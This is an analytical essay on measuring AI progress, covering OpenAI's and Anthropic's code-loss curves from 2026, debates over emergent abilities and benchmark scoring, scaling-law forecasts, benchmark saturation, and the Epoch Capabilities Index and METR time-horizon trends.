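| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Usable step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | below 0.80 | above 45% | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |

The losses are far below the values near 2 in the earlier experiments because the test text is source code, which is more predictable than web pages. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know which ones. At a loss in that range, a model gives the correct token a probability of about one half, which is equivalent to storing the token in about one bit.

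The models most relevant to whether progress plateaued are missing from the table, but Zvi Mowshowitz describes them in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had almost the same loss as GPT-4, from March 2023. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 in early 2026. Loss dropped by a very large amount between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and dropped further with an internal model. The exception during the flat period was GPT-4.5, whose loss was close to that of GPT-5.5, which came after improvement had resumed.

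The anonymous employees of 2024 were partly right. OpenAI's standard base models had stopped getting better at predicting the company's code, and they didn't improve for another year. The figures are more believable because OpenAI had little reason to invent such an unflattering period. But Orion, the model in the original complaint, did improve. Raschka takes the chart as support for his position from the year before, that pretraining was boring but not plateauing. The chart clearly supports him for 2026, but for 2025 it does so only through GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's other models that year show no such progress.

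METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the published losses, placing the bend where it best fit the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. At the second rate, it would fall by 0.12 in nine months, more than it fell from 2022 to the bend. Cotra and Denain left the internal model out of the fit, so the steeper line doesn't depend on it.

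The comparison between the two slopes is less certain than the figure of seven times suggests. The Swedish site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR now puts the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

The first line also averages over two quite different periods. A slope of 0.022 a year from the start of 2022 to February 2026 gives a total fall in loss of about 0.09, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was about 0.08. That step took at most 15 months, so the loss was then falling by at least 0.064 a year. Progress in 2026 is at most two and a half times as fast as that. The chart could equally well show a long interruption followed by a return to something nearer the old pace.

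### Why the loss stayed flat and then fell

The horizontal axis of OpenAI's chart is the date rather than compute, so neither the flat stretch nor the drop tests the power law. Several models trained in a row with similar compute and methods would produce a flat stretch, and a much larger run after them would produce a drop.

Suppose loss on OpenAI's code follows a power law with the exponent of 0.178 from the Chinchilla refit and a floor of 0.50. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would then cut the reducible loss from 0.41 to 0.26, which takes 13 times the compute. With a floor of 0.30 it would take 5 times, with 0.60 about 40 times, and with 0.70 more than 1,000 times. The exponent for code may well differ, and Pachocki concedes that nobody knows the floor. Still, for floors up to about 0.60, an ordinary power law could explain the drop, given a few years of larger budgets and better methods. The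 drop therefore doesn't show that returns to scale have improved, just as the flat stretch didn't show that they had collapsed.

A pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw, gives the simplest account of the timing in *gw's Shortform* (2026). gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated benefits together. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI also had far more computing power than its last successful run had used. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have left time for a second, larger run, perhaps overlapping with the first. gw calls this account the null hypothesis and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

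This account fits the dates well but needs one amendment for GPT-4.5, which was a larger run and did reach a lower loss. OpenAI lacked a larger model that was cheap enough to become its standard product. If the account is right, the decline should slow when the accumulated compute and research have run out, because a company can release a backlog only once. The decline has lasted less than a year, which is too short to test this.

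gw's explanation includes better compute efficiency, meaning more performance from the same compute, but that alone could account for most of the drop. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year had used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many considerably less. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic staff clarified that the figure includes post-training. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so most of these much more capable models took at most five times as much. A reply to backslashN points out that the largest Claude models may have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. This evidence doesn't show how much compute OpenAI used for GPT-5.2 or GPT-6.2, and without that figure outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from more compute and how much from better use of it.

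AI systems that help with AI research are a more dramatic explanation for the bend, but the timing is evidence against it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code on their own. At the start of 2026, the median researcher used them only modestly. Until June, the agents' total running time was below the total hours of human work. By mid-August, it was 3.1 times the human total, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent computing a day.

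GPT-5.3 appeared in February, and its pretraining must have begun in 2025, before most of this growth. Agents could have contributed more to GPT-6.2 and to the newest internal model, but even there the evidence is indirect. Researchers ran more experiments in August than in any earlier month on record, but they also had more computing power, and they still did nearly all the high-level planning themselves.

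The curve's shape could also be partly an artefact. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has raised this worry, and Mowshowitz considers it possible but unlikely. Each of the three possible causes would distort a different part of the chart.

The first is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI changed to one with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 per token instead of 0.91, so a real improvement of 0.05 might not appear on the chart. This could help to explain the flat stretch, but not the drop in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again and the new one produced more tokens. Reporting the loss per byte would settle whether the tokenizer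 affected the curve.

OpenAI also acknowledges that the test set is small. Chance therefore affects the results, but its effect is limited because every model is tested on the same text, so an unusually hard file raises all their losses. Noise could easily reorder models whose losses differ by 0.01, and it could move the date of the bend by a few months, but it is unlikely to produce a fall of 0.15 spread over several successive models.

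The hardest artefact to rule out is a change in training data. Raschka lists the share of code in pretraining among the dull decisions that may still bring gains. A model trained on more code will predict code better, but it may predict history or law no better than before. In that case, the loss on OpenAI's test set would be correct, but it would be wrong to read it as a measure of general intelligence. OpenAI has not published a second curve for the same models on text other than code, which would show how much of the drop is general.

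### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling-law papers and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki with Anthropic's loss curve. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the curve runs from Claude 1 to the latest internal models. The two companies use different test data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights.

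Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the reason is that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

This is strong evidence against the idea that pretraining in general hit a limit between 2023 and 2025, because a shortage of good text or a breakdown of the power law should have affected both companies. The flat stretch came from something particular to OpenAI, as gw's account implies, or from how OpenAI measured loss. The faster fall in 2026 appears in both curves, so it is less likely to be a quirk of OpenAI's small test set. Two companies are still a small sample, and both may have added code to their training data at about the same time, since both were competing to sell coding agents.

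Both companies published these curves voluntarily. Such curves would be weaker evidence under a rule that limited loss. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call the recent acceleration remarkable but warn that developers could game the measure. They suggest that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would give almost no probability to many ordinary words, so its high loss on normal text would make it look weak.

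### Equal losses, unequal scores

Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning brought Anthropic's models large gains on the ECI and other measures with almost no change in loss. OpenAI's models are the clearest example. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, has nearly the same loss as the reasoning models o1 and o3, released within the following year. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI lists o3 slightly lower, at 147.06. With either score for o3, its lead over GPT-4o is more than twice GPT-5.4 Pro's lead over GPT-5 (158.55 to 150).

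OpenAI's models improved faster than before during the years when its loss hardly moved. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of four capability measures sped up with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist breaks down the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later, may have caused both jumps.

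The reverse also happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly but neither the ECI nor METR's own index showed a matching acceleration. Epoch AI's scores for OpenAI's models show no clear acceleration in the first weeks. From o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5.2 Pro in December, the score rose by 8 points, or about 12 a year. From GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, it rose by 3.5 points, or about 15 a year. The uncertainty on each score is around 2 points, which is too large to tell the two rates apart.

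Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered a possible explanation on 5 December, which Techkoll summarizes. A model's results depend on how well it predicts text and how effectively it uses many output tokens, for instance to reason through a problem in steps. The balance between these two abilities has varied across OpenAI's models over time. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so getting better at using them can raise a model's scores while its loss stays almost the same. METR published this as a preliminary note, which gets less review than its reports.

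The hypothesis easily explains 2024 and 2025, when the loss was flat and scores rose, but 2026 is harder. If better prediction also raises scores, the sudden fall in loss should have made the indices rise faster, unless progress in using output tokens slowed at about the same time. Testing models without letting them reason before answering would help to separate prediction from the use of output tokens. If the hypothesis is right, scores on such tests should be nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5, and climb quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards.

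## How loss turns into benchmark scores

The same fall in loss can raise a benchmark score by different amounts, even for a base model that answers without reasoning first. Loss is an average over every token in a body of text, while a benchmark score is based on correct answers to a particular set of questions. The same steady improvement can look like a jump, a gradual rise or a plateau, depending on how the benchmark is scored.

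### The S-shaped curve

On a ten-step task that earns credit only if every step is right, the success rate is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power, assuming errors are independent. Accuracies per step of 80, 90, 95 and 99 percent give success rates of about 11, 35, 60 and 90 percent.

When each step is a single token, the success rate can be calculated from the loss. A model with a loss of ℓ on each answer token gives the right token a probability of e^(−ℓ), so it produces the whole ten-token answer with probability e^(−10ℓ). In the table below, the loss halves from each row to the next. If loss follows a power law with no floor, each halving takes the same multiple of compute, so the rows would be evenly spaced on a log-compute axis.

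| Loss per step | Accuracy per step | Success on ten steps | Gain in success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% | |
| 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 13.5% | 11.7 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 36.8% | 23.3 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 60.7% | 23.9 |
| 0.025 | 98% | 77.9% | 17.2 |
| 0.0125 | 99% | 88.2% | 10.4 |

The loss halves from each row to the next, but a researcher who had only the first two models would probably conclude that the task was out of reach. Task scores in the middle rows look like a breakthrough, and those in the last rows look like the start of a plateau. Accuracy per step shows a different pattern, with gains that shrink from the start.

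A longer task moves the whole curve to the right on this axis but does not make the rise any steeper. With twenty steps, the success rate in each row is the same as the ten-step rate in the row above.

Multiple-choice tests have a floor, because guessing among four options scores 25 percent on average. They also have a threshold, because a model usually gets full credit if it gives the right option the highest probability. Raising that probability from 30 to 40 percent may turn a wrong answer into a right one, while raising it further to 95 percent doesn't change the score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows how such a threshold can make smooth progress look like a sudden jump. If every question were equally hard, the model would reach the threshold on all of them together and the score would jump. Most benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, so the model reaches it at different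 times and the score rises more gradually.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones didn't, so extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters (about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute), and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, models trained with around 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

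A benchmark score that stays flat as models grow can still rise at a larger scale. One example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell when a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance at any size, and GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, later beat chance without a major change to either.

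Wei and colleagues already saw that the scoring might be partly responsible for the jumps. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks, the loss on the correct answer fell even among small models whose scores hadn't changed. They considered this explanation incomplete because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the model doesn't have to get a long answer entirely right.

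In 2023, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, argued that the choice of metric was the main cause. The table above uses their mathematical model, which assumes that loss falls smoothly, tokens are independent and answers get no partial credit. (They acknowledge in a footnote that the tokens aren't really independent.) They tested the mathematical model on GPT-3 models multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. The GPT-3 models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when scored by exact match, but performance improved smoothly with size when the same outputs were scored by roughly how many tokens were wrong.

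"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also attributes sudden jumps in scores to small test sets. A model with a true success rate of 1.8 percent has about a 40 percent chance of getting nothing right on a 50-question test. With more questions, every GPT-3 model tested scored above chance, even by exact match. In BIG-Bench, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the right answer.

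Changing the metric can remove a false jump, but it can also hide a real one. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that a Brier score can improve a great deal while a model learns nothing about the questions. If the right answers are spread evenly over four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has a Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives each option 25 percent has a score of 0.75. Lower is better, so the second model scores better even though both ignore the question. The paper found that scores on MMLU and a similar Chinese test stayed near chance until pretraining loss fell below a threshold, and that the threshold remained under continuous metrics.

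Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found another source of jumps by repeating the same training with different random seeds. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful models and their average accuracy both rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained one model at each size could see either a jump or a smooth climb, depending on the seeds.

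The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. They saw the same pattern when they reset the last layer of a 500-million-parameter language model in 80 different ways and retrained each version on a mixture containing 10 percent MMLU questions. Some versions learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and others scored close to zero. Nobody can afford to repeat a frontier pretraining run 80 times, so we don't know how much this kind of luck affects the largest models.

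Both sides of the dispute seem to be partly right. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the choice of metric explains some of the reported cases, but researchers have also observed sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the losses on individual examples and inside models during training. Researchers still can't tell which jumps in behavior reflect a real change in how a model works.

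Even if a jump in scores is an artefact of scoring, it can matter in practice. A program that fails its tests is no use to a customer, even if only a few of its tokens are wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that people usually care about the all-or-nothing result, and that researchers may find the smooth metric only after the jump has happened. If so, they can use it to explain the jump but could not have used it to predict the jump.

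### Forecasting scores from loss or compute

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss on only 18 of the tasks, or 39 percent. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, fluctuated too much to show a clear line, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

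The relationship between loss and benchmark scores can also depend on which text researchers use to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on a sentence-completion benchmark called HellaSwag. When loss was measured on C4, both groups of models followed the same line relating loss to score. When it was measured on computer code, the C4 models scored much better than the RedPajama models even at a worse loss. This matters for interpreting OpenAI's published loss curve, which shows loss only on code.

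Apparently minor choices in the experiment matter too. Lourie and colleagues could compare the earlier results with a second set of models on ten of the tasks, and the trends clearly differed on three. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, the second set showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss, while the wider range in the first set revealed one.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion at Apple. They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens, and measured accuracy on 12 benchmarks. For a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, they fitted

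−ln Q = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests they first rescaled Q so that guessing counted as zero. The formula gives an S-shaped curve, and it has the same form as the ten-step example, in which the negative log of the success rate is ten times a loss that follows a power law. Krajewski and colleagues do not offer an explanation for why real benchmarks should follow it.

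A curve that predicts benchmark scores directly from compute was fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used to predict runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Many researchers instead forecast the loss from compute and then the score from the loss. On the same data, that method's errors were about three times as large, because a mistake in the first step carries over into the second.

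Krajewski and colleagues at Apple disagree with Lourie and colleagues partly because the two groups define success differently. Lourie's group counts an S-shaped rise as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate, whereas Krajewski's group expects one. Krajewski's group also kept the training recipe the same and, when fitting the curve, left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. Their method works once scores on a benchmark have started to rise, but a developer can't use it to predict when flat scores will do so. The choice of training data can also keep scores flat. When they trained on C4 alone, accuracy on code and mathematics stayed at chance.

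A developer may care less about the average model than about the best score that a given amount of compute can buy. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated this from about 5,000 existing evaluations and more than 2,000 new ones. Most of the models had been through post-training, by many different developers. On each of six benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve that 98 percent of models should fall on or below:

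score = floor + range / (1 + e^(−(a + b·log₁₀ C)))

Here C is the compute used to pretrain the base model. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimated attainable score was 83 percent on instruction following (IFEval), 54 percent on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark (MATH Level 5) and 42 percent on graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

To test the method, they fitted the curves to models from one period and checked them against models from the next, usually about three months later. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models on or below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent, so at most about 4 percent of new models beat the curve. The 2 points refer to the share of models, not to the accuracy of the predicted scores. Across all six benchmarks, the average error in this share was 2.2 points, against 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute.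 The test covered only amounts of compute already in the earlier data, so it shows that the relationship was fairly stable over time but not that it extends to larger models.

Mathematics was the clear exception. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated attainable score on MATH Level 5 rose from 3 percent at the start of the data to 94 percent at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that depends more on knowledge than MATH does, it rose from 15 to 52 percent, and larger models kept a clear advantage. Some of these gains may come from training models of the same size on more tokens. But base models scored close to the best post-trained models on MMLU-Pro and far below them on MATH, which suggests that post-training produced much of the gain in mathematics. A rising mathematics score is therefore weak evidence about the returns to pretraining.

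### Small gains per step and long tasks

The argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that small gains per step matter a great deal on long tasks rests on a short formula. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps without a mistake with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to one half and taking logs gives

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.5 percent therefore doubles the length of task that the model completes half the time, from about 69 steps to 138. If each step is a single token, −ln p is the loss on that step, and the formula becomes n = 0.693/loss. Halving the loss always doubles this length, even when accuracy rises only slightly.

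The doubling would stop if scaling could not eliminate some errors. With a permanent error rate of 0.2 percent per step, the model could not get past about 346 steps at any scale.

The paper's experiments show how far real models' errors are from being independent and constant. In the test, a model gets a list of words, each with a number. On each turn it is given one of the words and has to look up its number and add it to a running total. Most models almost always got the first step right, but within 15 turns even the best of the group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of still being correct. The first step is the easiest because the total starts at zero and the model doesn't really have to add, but accuracy kept falling in later turns too.

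To isolate the effect of a model's own errors, the experimenters replaced its earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of mistakes. At turn 100, even models with more than 200 billion parameters became less accurate as the share of mistakes rose, though they were almost perfect when the history had none. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

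This effect can't change how long a model goes before its first mistake, because until then the history contains no mistakes. It matters for tasks in which a model can make a mistake and carry on. The formula assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, so it understates the length of task that a model can finish if it notices and corrects its errors.

The formula is also too pessimistic when errors cluster in certain tasks. Suppose a model averages 99 percent accuracy per step, with 99.9 percent on half its tasks and 98.1 percent on the other half. Its overall success rate then falls to one half at about 115 steps, rather than the 69 given by the formula. If accuracy declines as a task gets longer, the formula is too optimistic. The formula therefore can't reliably convert a benchmark score into a number of steps.

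The basic point, that small differences in accuracy per step can produce large differences in the length of task a model can complete, holds up better than the formula. The experimenters also measured how many additions models could do in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80 percent of the time. Among reasoning models of 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If errors were independent, these results would correspond to accuracies of about 99.99 and 99.81 percent per step, and the two models would score almost the same on a benchmark of single additions. Repeated addition differs greatly from most paid work, where the right plan is often unclear and the actions vary in difficulty.

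### Saturated benchmarks

Scores at the top of the S-curve reflect the limits of the benchmark as well as the capability of the models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. The paper defines a benchmark as saturated when its top scores approach the highest level that seems achievable and it can no longer reliably separate the best models. For each benchmark, the paper divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the expected noise in that gap to get R. The saturation index, exp(−R²), is close to 1 when the leading models are indistinguishable.

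The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated the noise. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions where the best model scores 95 percent and the fifth-best 92 percent, the ordinary standard error of the gap is about 1.1 points, which makes the index less than 0.001. But they replaced the number of questions with its square root, about 32 here, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results. That raises the standard error to 6.2 points and the index to 0.79, which they class as high saturation. When they used the full number of questions instead, only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of their five categories, though the ranking changed little. The index also doesn't measure how high the scores are, so it can't distinguish a solved benchmark from one on which every model is stuck at a low score.

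Fifty-five percent of benchmarks over five years old were saturated, compared with 43 percent of those under two, but the trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, which is too few to show that secrecy doesn't help.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* applies the index to different kinds of task. Saturated mathematics benchmarks have top scores close to 100 percent, while most writing benchmarks level off far below that. The paper attributes the difference to prompts that don't contain enough information to determine the right answer. Some of the missing information can be supplied, such as a relevant document or a clearer specification, but some can't, such as the taste of an unknown reader. A larger model alone wouldn't remove the plateau in either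 case.

Wrong answer keys also cap scores. If 5 percent of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 95 percent. A model that improves from 90 to 98 percent true accuracy would go from 85.5 to 93.1 percent on such a test. Its true error rate would fall by four-fifths, but its measured error rate would fall by only about half. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems, including wrong answers, ambiguous questions and leaked test data, in 40 of their 60 benchmarks. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) corrects existing benchmarks and then counts a model as reliable only if it scores 100 percent. Six of its corrected sets cover mathematics, ranging from single operations to high-school problems, so that readers can see at what difficulty models start making errors.

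Contamination usually has the opposite effect, since a model that has seen the questions in training can score higher without being more capable. Zhang and colleagues looked for it in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition whose problems became public that February. They used each model's score on an older benchmark, MATH-500, to predict its AIME score, then checked whether models released after the competition did better than predicted. Across 90 models, the later ones had a small advantage, but it could have been due to chance (p = 0.15). The test can't rule out modest contamination, and it wouldn't detect contamination that raised both scores together.

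Even a benchmark that starts out very difficult can measure progress only until scores approach the maximum. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. If the best score on such a test reaches 97 percent, it can rise only 3 more points, so a chart of the scores has to flatten. That flattening would be almost no evidence of whether models were still getting better at mathematics.

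A stricter scoring rule can give high-scoring models some room to improve again. A benchmark could give credit for a question only if the model answers it correctly five times in a row. Under this rule, a model with 97 percent accuracy would score 86 percent if every try had the same independent chance of error, but still 97 percent if it always failed the same 3 percent of questions. A large drop would suggest errors that occur on some tries but not others, which a single try mostly misses.

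## Capability trends across released models

Individual benchmarks saturate, so tracking progress over several years requires a measure that remains useful for longer. Two such measures are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon, which is based on the length of the tasks a model can complete.

### One scale for many benchmarks

The ECI draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and needs at least four scores for each model. Epoch AI developed it with researchers from Google DeepMind, using a statistical method from educational testing. The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and predicts

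score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as capability passes its difficulty. A program then searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores together.

Suppose a is 1 for both an easy benchmark and a hard one. Model A scores 50 percent on the easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 88 percent on the easy benchmark and 12 percent on the hard one, so its capability is two units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and two units below the hard one's. Model C scores 50 percent on the hard benchmark, so its capability is four units above A's. This gap would be hard to measure with either benchmark alone, since A would score about 2 percent on the hard one and C about 98 percent on the easy one.

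The formula doesn't fix the size of a unit or the zero point. Epoch AI set them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. In Epoch AI's August 2026 list, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.48, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 159.33 to 165.76. By late November the record was 173, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* entry. GPT-5.2 had ranked second when it came out in December 2025 and was 44th by then.

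Gemini 3 Pro, the record holder of November 2025, scores 153 on the same November scale, so the record rose by about 20 points in a year. New results also change the scores of old models. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, went from 149.97 in the August list to 152 in November. Scores are therefore comparable only within one version of the index, and a difference of a point or two means little.

### How long a task can a model complete?

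METR researchers introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. Professionals attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve:

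p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and β sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the time horizon. Written in logarithms, this is Epoch AI's formula, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty.

GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely among tasks of about that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR warns that the task lengths come from timing people new to the project, who are slower than an experienced employee would be. The tasks are also self-contained and gradable by a program, but models do worse on messier work.

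The longest time horizons are the least certain. In February 2026 METR estimated 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. That interval spans four doublings, or more than two years of progress at METR's original pace of one doubling every seven months. When a model succeeds on most of the available tasks, the estimate of the task length at which its success rate would fall to one half depends on a handful of very long tasks. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

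A doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year. The original paper noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points for that period. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models on a larger set of tasks in January 2026, and most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals. The growth rate changed more than the values did. A post on the update, *METR Time Horizons*, puts growth at tenfold a year, a doubling about every 3.6 months.

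METR fits an exponential trend because an exponential matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. An S-shaped curve, which would eventually level off, is harder to rule out. Its early part looks exponential, so small differences in the data produce very different estimates of where it would level off. METR rejects the S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown, which is reasonable for describing the past but gives little evidence of how far the trend will continue.

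### The break of 2024

The ECI record has stalled before. GPT-4 scored 126.19 in March 2023, and no model beat it for almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus scored 0.3 points higher. Progress then became faster than it had been before GPT-4, even though the stall could have looked like a plateau in early 2024.

According to Aigazine, Epoch AI first estimated that record-setting models improved by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.3 from then onwards. Epoch AI now divides these models by type instead of by date, and finds gains of 6 points a year for models without reasoning training and 14 for reasoning models. The faster rate is roughly double the slower one or somewhat more, depending on how the data are divided.

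Epoch AI checked whether the bend was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and testing how well each predicted the following six months. A separate straight line for each type of model worked best on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't establish a precise growth rate.

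A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. The analysis had only about a year of earlier data for comparison, so it could easily have missed an acceleration. But the measures that did accelerate all rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Progress on writing or legal judgment may not have sped up in the same way.

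### Why did Anthropic's models speed up?

Anthropic's trend steepened later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on more than eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives its main figures. Scores on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the estimate was 1.4.

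METR guesses that AI systems doing research work cause about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

nostalgebraist instead suggests large-scale reinforcement learning, which would also explain OpenAI's earlier speed-up. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the frontier should by now be moving four times as fast as before 2024. But the acceleration of 2024 came from OpenAI's models, and each company has sped up only once, by about the same factor. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, which were too weak at the time, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's should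 need a different cause.

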